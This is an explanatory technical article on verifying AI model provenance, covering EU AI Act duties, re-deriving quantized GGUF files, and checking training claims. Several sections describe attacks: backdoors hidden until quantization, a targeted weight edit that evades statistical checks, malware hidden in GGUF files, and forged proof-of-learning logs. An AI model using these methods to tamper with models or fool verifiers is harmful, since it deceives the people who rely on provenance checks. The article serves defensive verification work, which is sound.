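The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, to document how they trained the model and the type and provenance of the data, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also give some information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information-sharing duties unless they pose a systemic risk, but their providers must still publish the summary. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply for those models.

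The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Providers will then have to describe which pre-trained models from other companies they used, how they changed them, and where the training data came from.

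Neither set of duties requires signed lineage. The people responsible must sign and date the test reports for a high-risk system, but an ordinary signature on the document is enough. Sharif maps his scheme to four articles of the Act, including Article 12 on record-keeping, but the mapping is his own, and Article 12 is about logging events while a high-risk system operates. A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model and becomes a provider generally needs to document only its own changes. Each company in a chain may therefore have a truthful description of its own step but no digest connecting that description to the files or to the previous step.

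## Checking converted and quantized versions against their source

Most users probably run into this missing link with quantized models. A provider releases weights at full precision, usually 16 bits each, and may sign them. Many people then run a much smaller file that somebody else made from those weights. The file is often in GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, which popular desktop tools such as Ollama and LM Studio use to run models. Hugging Face's transformers library now runs GGUF files efficiently too, as Sun announced in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (2026).

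Suppose another developer, Carla, quantizes the weights of tidetalk 1.2 to about four bits each and uploads the result under her own account. Her file's digest doesn't match any that Ana signed, so Carla's users can't verify the file with Ana's signature. Carla can sign the file herself to show that she released it, but her signature would be just as valid if she had put a backdoor in the weights.

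Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". They recommend checking signatures and recording the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. Checking signatures works for exact copies, but Carla's file has no original to match. Ana could publish and sign a quantized version herself, but users want many different sizes. One popular repository offers 23 quantized versions of a single small model.

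The alternative is re-derivation, in which somebody repeats Carla's conversion and compares the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) measured how often outsiders have enough information to do this.

### What determines the bytes

Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where Q is the quantized file and T is the conversion. The inputs are:

- W, the full-precision weights.
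- θ, the recipe, which sets the number format for each tensor.
- C, the calibration data. For GGUF this is an importance matrix, or imatrix, a file of statistics about which weights matter most. The publisher gets it by running the model on sample text.
- M, the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.
- E, the environment, meaning the release of the quantization program, the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings.

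A signature on the weights fixes only W. The name of a quantized version, such as Q4_K_M, doesn't fully specify the recipe either, because it refers to a preset that the publisher can override. Debian's manual page for *llama-quantize* lists options for choosing the format of individual tensors, removing layers and changing metadata. It also lists an option for quantizing an already quantized model, with a warning that this can severely reduce quality.

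The reason for including the environment is less obvious, and comes from how the program picks its numbers. It divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block and a small whole number, or code, for each weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. (Some formats also store a minimum for each block.) Take a block with the weights 0.32, −0.11, 0.49 and 0.18, and two candidate scales:

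| Scale | Codes | Recovered weights | Total squared error | Error if the third weight counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3, −1, 5, 2 | 0.30, −0.10, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.0010 | 0.0109 |
| 0.07 | 5, −2, 7, 3 | 0.35, −0.14, 0.49, 0.21 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |

In a procedure called the scale search, the program tries many scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. Here it would keep 0.10. If the imatrix made the third weight a hundred times as important as the others, it would keep 0.07, and all four codes would change. When two scales are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is kept, so two machines may store different codes even if both run the program correctly.

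Compilers can cause such rounding differences. To compute a × b + c, a processor can round the product and then round the sum, but many processors have a fused instruction that rounds only once, at the end. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The fused instruction subtracts 5.60 from the unrounded product and gets 0.0088. Replacing the separate operations with the fused one is called floating-point contraction. Fused operations can be more precise (Intel, 2026), and Intel's compiler uses them by default.

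### A census of popular files

Liu and Tsai started with the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They scored one file from each, a Q4_K_M version where possible, and downloaded only its header. They then checked whether an outsider could get the source weights and the calibration data, and whether the publisher had recorded the program's version and the build environment.

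| Finding | Repositories |
|---|---|
| In scope | 198 |
| Enough recorded to meet the protocol | 0 |
| Source weights and calibration data obtainable | 148 |
| The same, if the repository itself must contain the full-precision file | 111 |
| llama.cpp release given on the model card | 19 |
| Compiler or processor type of the build given anywhere | 0 |

The zero measures disclosure, so rebuilding some of the files might still be possible. It is partly a result of the file format, because GGUF has no field for the build environment and no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Publishers could have given the details on their model cards, but of the 19 cards that named a release, 18 came from two publishers who use standard templates.

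A verifier who has no record of the conversion environment can still guess it and rebuild the file. If the rebuilt file matches, the guess was good enough, because an accidental match is practically impossible. If it doesn't match, the verifier can't tell whether the guess was wrong or somebody tampered with the file, so missing records do the most harm when a file is suspicious.

The requirement is also stricter than necessary for some files. Liu and Tsai expect the environment to matter for the 154 of 198 files that use formats with a scale search, but they haven't shown that it matters for the other 44.

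The figure of 148, however, is generous because a fine-tuned model counts if its parent's weights are public, even though those aren't the weights the publisher quantized. Requiring the full-precision file to be in the same repository avoids this mistake and gives 111. Both figures assume that a file with no trace of an imatrix was made without one, although a publisher can remove the trace.

Even in this area, ordinary software has better provenance records than models do. The PyPI page *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates* describes gguf_clone, a small tool for making GGUF files. The tool has a signed attestation that gives its source commit, release workflow and transparency log entry. GGUF has no standard place to record the same facts about the files people make with the tool.

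### Rebuilding the published files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild some of the files from four repositories of Alibaba's Qwen models. All four came from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository has the full-precision file, the imatrix and the name of the llama.cpp release. They rebuilt two versions of each model, Q4_K_M and the eight-bit Q8_0, on an ARM-based Apple computer and on an x86 workstation.

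They compared the digest of each tensor and not of the whole file, because the quantization program writes the location of the imatrix on the publisher's disk into the header. Counting a file as matched only if every tensor matched, their results for the eight files were:

| What the verifier used | ARM, default build | ARM, contraction off | x86, either build |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card's information, with the published weights and imatrix | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
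| The same, plus the format of every tensor | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Only one file, a Q8_0 version, matched from the card's information. No Q4_K_M file matched on either machine, though some came closer than others. For the smallest model, 140 of 335 tensors matched on ARM with the default build, and 260 matched on x86.

Liu and Tsai also write that three Q4_K_M files can be rebuilt "from disclosed inputs alone on the publisher's architecture", which seems to contradict this. The three must be the Qwen3.5 files, which matched on x86 only after Liu and Tsai supplied the format of every tensor. The model card doesn't give those formats, but the published file's header does, and they seem to count that as disclosure. This is reasonable, since anyone checking a file has its header. A dishonest publisher could still choose formats that make the model worse, but couldn't choose the values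 stored in them. If the header counts as disclosure, a verifier willing to guess the environment could rebuild at least three of the 198 files in the census.

On x86, the recipe alone raised the number of matching files from one to seven. The default x86 build in these releases doesn't use contraction in the relevant code, so turning it off changes nothing. On ARM, a match requires both the recipe and the right contraction setting. Even with both, two Q8_0 files failed to match on ARM, each because of a single tensor in which all-zero blocks had different codes for the same values.

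The file that failed in all six configurations Liu and Tsai tried was the Q4_K_M version of a model with 7 billion parameters. At best, 170 of its 339 tensors matched. It was made with an older release that adapts its code to whatever processor compiles it, so if the publisher didn't note which machine made such a file, checking it may never be possible.

Two further tests support the explanation about recipes. When Liu and Tsai rebuilt all 23 quantized versions of the smallest model on x86, they matched none using the model card alone, but all 23 once they had the recipe. For an IBM Granite model, supplying the recipe raised the number of matching tensors in the Q4_K_M version from 263 to all 363. However, the same publisher quantized all these models, and Liu and Tsai describe the repositories they name as best cases, so the success rate for typical repositories could be much lower.

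They also checked the step before quantization for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by converting Alibaba's checkpoint to a 16-bit GGUF file. The result was identical to the publisher's 16-bit file, which extends the chain back to the weights Alibaba released. But when they quantized that file with four builds of the older release, they got three different outputs, none of which matched the published quantized file.

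### Calibration data as an input

In all these rebuilds, Liu and Tsai used the publisher's released imatrix. They also tried to recompute it from the same model and sample text. The new imatrix had the right structure, but all 186 entries differed from the published ones, typically by about 5.5 parts in 100,000. When they quantized the model again with the recomputed imatrix, keeping everything else the same, 141 of 335 tensors changed.

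Turning off contraction didn't help, and the ARM and x86 machines also disagreed with each other. The publisher may have computed the imatrix in a way that Liu and Tsai didn't test, perhaps on a GPU. The publisher therefore has to release the imatrix itself, not just a link to the sample text, and the record has to include the imatrix's digest.

### One compiler setting

To isolate the effect of the environment, Liu and Tsai quantized the same source file into four formats on both machines, using one llama.cpp release and no imatrix. Repeated conversions on the same machine produced byte-identical files. Between machines, the Q8_0 files matched, but the files in the three formats that use a scale search differed.

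They then compiled the program with `-ffp-contract=off`, which turns contraction off, and all four formats matched. The processors round a separate multiplication or addition the same way. The earlier results differed because the ARM build fused some of these operations and the x86 build did not.

Turning contraction off has almost no effect on quality. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. It rose 0.06%, from 10.744 with the default ARM build to 10.750 with contraction off. The standard error was 0.005, so the difference of 0.006 could easily be chance. They tested only one model and one format.

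3GPP's *Resolve #883* describes the same problem in audio or speech codec code. The code's output stopped being identical on ARM Macs after version 14 of Apple's compiler began using contraction by default, and the developers fixed it with the same option.

Most differences between builds of ordinary software are easier to remove because they don't affect what the program computes. For instance, when Debian's reproducibility tests flagged llama.cpp itself, Reinholdtsen (2026, *Bug#1113813*) traced the difference to the contents of a manual page. Removing such text wouldn't help with a quantized model, because the differences are in the weights.

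The developer of ggufpacker, a tool for repeatable GGUF conversions, discovered the effect of contraction before Liu and Tsai did. In July 2026, the developer proposed the fix to llama.cpp in pull request 25353, which would turn contraction off for the quantization code. The pull request was still open in September, so default builds on different machines could still produce different results. Publishers can already turn contraction off themselves when they compile the program.

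Ggufpacker records the inputs to a conversion, repeats the conversion on several machines, and publishes attestations that the results are identical. For files made before the fix, it reproduces Q8_0 files exactly, but for most formats with a scale search it has to store corrections and can't attest that the published file follows from its source.

### Why a close match isn't enough

If honest rebuilds differ only slightly, a verifier might accept files that are close enough. Liu and Tsai tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Turning on contraction changed 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. Changing a code by one step moved a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much. Counting the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations therefore distinguished honest rebuilds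 from random tampering quite well.

An attacker can still hide changes that stay below the threshold. A verifier who knows which two environments to compare could miss about 200,000 random one-step edits among the model's 1.1 billion four-bit weights. If the verifier must allow for every environment that Liu and Tsai used for calibration, the number rises to about two million, and it would probably rise further with more environments.

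Testing with random edits also understates the danger. Liu and Tsai made small changes to the weights that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical tests flagged the change. The method failed on one of the three prompts they tried, but it shows that these statistics can't be relied on for security. The per-layer error limits in Sharif's proposal for the IETF have the same weakness. (Liu and Tsai cite a second version of that proposal, dated 26 August 2026, so the one that expired in October had a successor.) Exact matching avoids this weakness because altering a single code changes the digest.

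### Checking only a sample

Re-deriving a whole file requires all the source weights, so checking a random sample of blocks might seem more practical. Carla would sign the root of a Merkle tree over all the blocks. A verifier would request blocks at random and re-derive only those.

Suppose the file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier checks k. The first check misses the altered blocks with probability 1 − m/N. Each later check is slightly less likely to miss, because the verifier doesn't pick the same block twice. The chance that every check misses is therefore at most

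(1 − m/N)^k ≤ e^(−km/N).

The chance of missing the alteration is below 5% if km/N is above ln 20, or about 3.0. The 1.1 billion four-bit weights come in groups of 256, so N is about 4.3 million. If the attacker altered 100 groups, a 95% chance of detection takes about 43,000 × 3.0, or 129,000 checks, which cover 3% of the file. With ten altered groups, it takes more than a million checks, and with one, it takes checking 95% of the file.

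Each group also needs a proof that it belongs to the signed tree. A proof consists of 23 digests, or 736 bytes, so 129,000 proofs take up about 95 MB. The verifier must also confirm that the matching source weights are genuine. If the provider signed only one digest for the whole source file, the verifier has to download the entire file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree over the source would avoid the full download, but sampling would still be weakest against attackers who change very little. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer to re-derive the whole file.

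### A signed manifest and independent rebuilders

For that to work, the person who quantizes a model has to sign a manifest of the inputs as well as the output. Carla's could look like this:

| Field | Value for Carla's file |
|---|---|
| Source weights | 16-bit GGUF of tidetalk 1.2, digest 6e0f…, converted from Ana's signed files |
| Recipe | Q4_K_M preset, with the format of every tensor |
| Calibration data | imatrix, digest b91c… |
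| Environment | llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type, contraction off |
| Other components | digests of the tokenizer, chat template and remaining metadata |
| Output | digest of the quantized file |

Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish their signed results, including mismatches, in a transparency log. Users could look up a file there without rebuilding it themselves. If an honest conversion always produces the same file, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a bad one. Anyone who doubted a reported mismatch could repeat the conversion.

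Turning contraction off makes this much easier, because rebuilders can use different processors and compilers and still expect the same bytes. With contraction on, they would have to copy Carla's environment closely or accept any of several legitimate outputs. The manifest should still record the setting, the program's release and the processor type, since Liu and Tsai tested only two combinations of processor and compiler.

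Rebuilding the files takes modest computing power. Liu and Tsai rebuilt models of up to 14 billion parameters on two ordinary machines. It may be harder to find people willing to rebuild thousands of files and publish the results.

SLSA provenance could list the imatrix among the resolved dependencies and the environment among the build parameters, so no new signing format is needed. Liu and Tsai found that none of the signing and attestation specifications they examined requires the imatrix or enough detail to recreate the environment. They want a standard profile that makes both mandatory.

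The approach may not cover every kind of quantization. Liu and Tsai studied llama.cpp, which quantizes on the CPU. Methods that run on a GPU, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not give identical results on different machines. Publishers might then have to rely on attestations from a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Changes outside the weights

A GGUF file also contains the chat template and metadata, and an attacker can add data after the last tensor. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all of the roughly 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of the files and later altered the chat template to help activate it.

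Comparing only the tensors, as in Liu and Tsai's trial, would not detect either change. A rebuilder has to check the whole file and allow only known harmless differences, such as the recorded location of the imatrix.

Plain digests remained useful after the discovery. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November 2026, but that one of the files was still available from Ollama under another name. KIberblick recognized the file by its SHA-256 digest in Ollama's manifest, without downloading the model.

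### An honest conversion of a malicious source

Re-derivation shows only that a file follows from its source, and the source itself may be malicious. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights whose harmful behaviour stays hidden until somebody quantizes them. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such attack on GGUF quantization. If Carla honestly converted a model like this, everyone who rebuilt her file would still report a match.

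Liu and Tsai tried the published code on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and didn't get a working attack. This is weak evidence of safety, since it was one preliminary run on a very small model. A publisher could also choose the calibration data maliciously, and the manifest would show only which data they used.

Users should therefore test the quantized version they plan to run, even if the full-precision model has passed the same tests. Compression can also weaken a model's built-in protections without hurting its performance on tasks, according to the guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Liu and Tsai cite a study of 327 GGUF files that found defective builds among official releases. Rebuilding a file with the same faulty recipe would reproduce the defect exactly.

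Some defences against these attacks change how the program rounds weights during quantization, which also changes the quantized model. A publisher who uses one would have to record it in the recipe and make sure others can repeat it exactly. Otherwise, anyone who rebuilds a protected model would report a mismatch.

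## Checking claims about how a model was trained

Carla's users can check her conversion by repeating it. Ana's claim that she trained tidetalk on certain data with certain code is harder to check, because an ordinary training run gives different weights each time. Tan and colleagues tie the signed record of a training run to the digest of the weights. This stops anyone from attaching the record to another model, but it doesn't stop Ana from writing a false record.

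People have several reasons to lie about how a model was trained. A company paid to train a model could stop early and keep the money it saves. A researcher could secretly train a model on the questions of a test later used to evaluate it. Someone could take another developer's model and claim to have trained it. *OVIG* (2026) notes that checks of a model's final behaviour can miss such deviations, so a verifier wants evidence about the training itself. The main options are to repeat parts of the training, to check a cryptographic proof of the computation, or to rely on hardware that signs a statement of what ran.

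### Repeating selected segments

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that trainers keep a log from which a verifier can repeat any part of the run. It works as follows:

1. The trainer saves the weights every k steps. The log also lists which examples each step used, with their digests, and the settings.
2. The trainer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have been first.
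3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims to have started from random numbers, a statistical test shows whether they fit the claimed distribution. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own.
4. The verifier loads a saved checkpoint W_t, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result W′ with the next saved checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance between W′ and W_{t+k} is at most a tolerance δ.

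A verifier can reproduce a short segment of training even when it can't reproduce the whole run, because rounding differences can grow for only k steps before the verifier restarts from a saved checkpoint. Repeating a segment also takes much less computation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), on verifying compliance with rules for large training runs, rejects repeating the whole run partly because that would take as much computation as the original training.

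Without the check on the starting weights, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps accurately, and claim that the stolen weights were the random starting point.

The log takes up a lot of space. One checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter is 14 GB, so 1,000 checkpoints take 14 TB, and more if the trainer also saves the optimizer's state. But the verifier needs to see only some of the training data. If they repeat 1% of the steps in each of three passes through the data, they see about 3% of the examples.

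### How much difference to allow

The tolerance has to be larger than the differences hardware causes in an honest rerun and much smaller than the distance between two independent training runs. Jia and colleagues suggested the average size of a few training updates as a starting point. When time is short, they advised checking the largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the data), because they expected forged logs to contain big jumps.

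*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with the original paper, reports that forgers could exploit both choices. If the tolerance is a fixed distance, a forger can invent checkpoints so close together that almost any discrepancy falls within it. If the verifier always checks the largest updates, the forger can include a few large, genuine ones and fake the rest.

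A more theoretical objection is that nobody has proved that working backwards from known final weights to a plausible training log takes more computation than training. Fang and colleagues found no practical attack of this kind, but concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of optimization in deep learning.

They proposed making the tolerance depend on the size of the update. If g is the update in the log and g′ is the verifier's, the segment passes only if

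‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

Tiny updates no longer help the forger, because the tolerance shrinks with them. With α = 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time. It is still fairly permissive, since it allows the two updates to point almost 60 degrees apart.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines a relative tolerance with randomly chosen segments. It divides the distance between the verifier's result and the logged result by the distance the verifier's weights moved. An exact repetition scores 0, while a forger who skipped the segment and logged the same checkpoint at both ends scores 1.

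The verifier sets the tolerance by training a reference model, repeating segments of that run, and multiplying the largest error by ten. This worked badly for a small image classifier whose GPU operations don't give exactly the same results each time. Its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 between runs. In one case with a tolerance of 0.65, a segment passed with an error of 0.58 although the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

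Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fraud without repeating any training, by comparing gradient statistics with those of the reference run. This caught some kinds of tampering. But when a forger filled the gaps with slightly altered statistics from genuine training, the detectors scored a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking repeated runs for statistical consistency where exact agreement is impossible, but the results from Nguyen and colleagues give reason to doubt that statistics alone would stop a careful forger.

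### Choosing segments at random

Suppose the company that trains Ana's model divides the training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 10 of them. Ana reruns 50 segments chosen at random. Each has about a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 50 are genuine is about 0.99^50, or 0.6. That gives her about a 40% chance of catching at least one false segment.

| Falsified segments out of 1,000 | Chance of catching one with 50 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
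|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 1 | 5% | 950 |

Random checks of training steps catch large frauds but can easily miss someone who tampers with a few steps to plant a backdoor. Sampling the blocks of a quantized file has the same weakness.

The figures hold only if every falsified segment fails when Ana repeats it and the company can't predict her choices. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits to each epoch's checkpoints by publishing the root of a Merkle tree. Segments are then drawn using a random value that didn't exist when the root was published. The trainer can delete the checkpoints that aren't drawn, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of checks is fixed, a trainer who sees the last one drawn can fake the rest of the run without being caught. Drawing all the segments at the end prevents this, but the trainer must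 keep every checkpoint until then.

Ana should also check that each segment starts with the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the model she received. Otherwise, the company could show her an accurate training log for one model and deliver another. *SciCheck* doesn't yet require these checks, although they would only involve comparing digests.

When Nguyen and colleagues faked 10% of a run and repeated ten segments, between 31% and 49% of the forged runs passed, compared with a predicted maximum of 35%. The complete system rejected none of the honest runs for two types of network and 4.4% for the image classifier. The largest models had only about 500,000 parameters, and the tests didn't include logs forged specifically to pass when segments are repeated. Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times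 as long as retraining the model, because the verifier must first train the reference model.

### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (*Training Witnesses*, 2026) moved most of this work to the trainer and tested it on much larger language models, with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their software records a short summary of the weights before and after every update, and repeats randomly chosen updates while training continues. The summary before each update must match the one recorded after the previous update.

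The software computes the summary by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns and hashing the result. For a row with two weights, (1, 2), and a fixed column (0.6, 0.8), the summary before hashing is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Changing only one weight always changes the summary, so a cheat has to change both to keep it at 2.2, for example to (5, −1). With a fixed matrix of ℓ columns, a change that keeps the summary the same has to alter more than ℓ weights in the same row. Liu and Sharma rely on this to prevent small, targeted changes between updates, and on the random repetitions to catch larger ones.

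For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. A verifier can also use the record to ask whether the trainer used a particular text, such as a test question.

The program that signs the record is the weak point, because it runs on the trainer's own machine. The mathematical guarantees depend on a cryptographic method protecting this program. The practical version uses obfuscation instead because it is faster, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour or extract its code. This seems risky if the trainer has much to gain from cheating, since researchers quickly recovered weights from obfuscated phone models.

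### Training that repeats exactly

If training can be repeated bit for bit, a verifier doesn't need to allow for small numerical differences. Some recent systems can repeat training this way, including the training software behind DeepSeek-V4 and OPEN-1B. Exact repetition also makes it possible to settle a disagreement between two trainers without repeating much of their work.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses a software library called RepOps, which performs additions in the same order on every type of GPU. A client gives the same training job to two companies. If their final weights have the same digest, the client accepts them. If not, a referee, who can be the client, finds the first point where the two training runs differ.

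If a job has 10,000 steps and each company reports the digests of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, the referee finds the first checkpoint where the digests differ, which narrows the dispute to 500 steps. The companies repeat those steps and report 20 more digests, which narrows it to 25 steps. Two more rounds narrow it to a single step. The companies then report digests for each operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee computes only the first operation on which they disagree and rejects the company that got it wrong. Each company repeats less than 6% of the training.

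RepOps made training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters take about 60% longer on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Since two companies each train the model, the total GPU time is about 3.2 times that of ordinary training. The client gets the right model if at least one company is honest, but if both submit the same false result, there is no dispute to investigate. Both companies also see all the data and the finished model, which rules the method out for many commercial models.

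Random sampling can miss a falsified training segment even when every segment can be repeated exactly. If Ana checks 50 of 1,000 segments at random and only one is falsified, she has a 95% chance of missing it.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of training could show that every step was correct while keeping the data and weights secret. Garg and colleagues defined the idea in 2023 and measured which parts of training took the most computation to prove, according to Allen and colleagues. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, covers training runs of many steps.

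The trainer first commits to the data and the starting weights. Software then turns each training step into equations between whole numbers, and the trainer generates a short proof that the committed data and the resulting weights satisfy them. The verifier checks the proof against the commitments.

Checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B. Computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A verifier can instead pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes three million. If C is wrong, the two results almost always differ. Many proof systems build on random checks of this kind, with extra steps that hide the numbers.

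The verifier saves work, but the trainer has to do far more. Arun and colleagues estimate that generating a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the original computation. At that rate, the proof for one day of training would take 27 years on the same hardware. They cite a figure of about 15 minutes per training step for Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system. This comes right after a figure for a network with 125 million parameters, but it isn't clear that both refer to the same network.

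Other systems are faster. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system by Sun and colleagues that takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, one update of a 7-billion-parameter model could take up to 12 minutes, and 100,000 updates could take up to about two years.

Fine-tuning is a more realistic target. *ReplayAudit* (2026), on checking outsourced fine-tuning, cites VeriLoRA, a system that proves the training of LoRA adapters, a common type of adapter. Its developers report 122 to 249 seconds of proving per step, or about 34 to 69 hours for a run of 1,000 steps. That might be acceptable for a valuable adapter. A later system, zkLLMPoT (October 2026), aims to prove the training of large language models. *OVIG* describes current proof systems as costly and hard to deploy for routine training of large models.

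The commitments can also support later audits. In ZkAudit, which Allen and colleagues describe, a provider proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the weights or the data, with a proof that the result is correct. These proofs do not show that the data was suitable, because a trainer who commits to a poisoned dataset and trains on it as stated will still have a valid proof.

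### What trusted hardware can sign

A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids most of this cost because the verifier trusts the hardware to report what it ran. The evidence comes from three operations:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the digest to a protected register R. The new value is H(R ‖ d), where d is the software's digest, so the final value depends on every component and on their order.
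2. **Quote.** The training program prepares a report with the digests of its data, settings and final weights. It can add a random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The processor signs the report together with the measurement, using a key that the chip's maker has certified. The signed result is called a quote.
3. **Verification.** The verifier checks the maker's certificate, makes sure that the firmware has no known flaws, and compares the measurement with the value they expect for the approved software.

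Somebody has to establish that expected value by reviewing the training code and building it. If the build is reproducible, verifiers can do this themselves. Otherwise, they may be able to identify the program that ran but not know what it does.

Even if the isolation works, someone who controls the rest of the machine can stop the job or restart it from an old checkpoint, so the training program should check the digest of every file it loads, including its own saved checkpoints.

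A compromised chip is worse, because someone who extracts its signing key can produce a quote for training that never happened. Spoczynski and colleagues did not design Atlas to resist physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. This is reasonable if the trainer rents a machine in somebody else's data centre, but less so if the trainer owns the hardware, because the people whose claims are in doubt can then open the machine.

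A quote can be correct even when the inputs are bad. If Ana's dataset contains planted posts, the quote will include the correct digest of the contaminated dataset. If the approved program runs any script the operator supplies, the report needs the script's digest too.

The overhead is small on ordinary processors. Besides their own tests of Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned models such as Llama 2 with less than 10% overhead. But GPUs need their own isolation and attestation, and Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in 2026 that hardware attestation didn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

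### Choosing and combining methods

The methods differ mainly in whom the verifier has to trust and who has to pay.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What others see | Reported cost | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random segments (Nguyen and colleagues) | the tolerance, and that the trainer couldn't predict the choices | the verifier sees sampled weights and data | 1.5 to 2.3 times retraining | 500,000 parameters |
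| Record of every update (Liu and Sharma) | an obfuscated program on the trainer's machine | a public record that hides the training method | up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2 billion parameters |
| Two trainers and a referee (Arun and colleagues) | that one of the trainers is honest | both trainers see everything | about 3.2 times ordinary training | 1 billion parameters |
| Cryptographic proof | the cryptography and its software | only the commitments and the proof | at least 10,000 times the computation, by one estimate | 10 million parameters; adapters |
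| TEE | the chip's maker, the chip and the approved software | only the digests and the quote | less than 10% more time | fine-tuning of models such as Llama 2 |

For a company with secret data and a large model, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is probably the only affordable choice currently. A verifier who doubts the hardware could also ask the trainer to save checkpoints inside the TEE, and then rerun a random sample of the training segments between them. A forger would then have to defeat both the TEE and the rerun.

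Much of a model's history doesn't need any of these methods. Under the proposal by Cesarano and Monperrus to repeat the deterministic steps, which they call compositional verification, only the training does. For tidetalk 2.0, the division could look like this:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People write answers to tide questions | signed record, since nobody can repeat it |
| Ana cleans the text and splits it into tokens | repeat and compare digests |
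| Ana trains the adapter on coastline-7b | repeated segments, a cryptographic proof or a TEE |
| Ana merges the adapter, coastline-7b and stormchat | repeat and compare digests |
| Ana quantizes the result | repeat with the recorded recipe and environment |

The output digest of each step has to appear as an input to the next. If Ana proves that she trained an adapter honestly but the merge used a different one, her proof does not apply to tidetalk. Repeating the cleaning step also requires a stored copy of the original text.

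Training an adapter takes much less computation than training its base model, so it might be practical for Ana to prove her own contribution. But stormchat and coastline-7b also need evidence from the people who trained them. Small error rates add up along such a chain. If a check wrongly rejects 4.4% of honest training runs, as *SciCheck* did for its image classifier, then three honest runs all pass only 87% of the time. If the laboratory that trained coastline-7b kept no checkpoints and used no TEE, it can't produce this evidence afterwards.

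## Tracing a model whose records are missing or disguised

Suppose a company releases marlin-7b, another invented model, and claims to have trained it from scratch. It publishes no checkpoints, attestations or lineage records. The laboratory behind coastline-7b thinks marlin's answers resemble coastline's, and suspects the company fine-tuned coastline and renamed it.

The laboratory has to measure how closely the suspect model resembles a candidate parent, then check how often unrelated models resemble each other that closely. Researchers call this measure of resemblance a fingerprint. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a detection signal that can support a claim of descent but can't prove one by itself.

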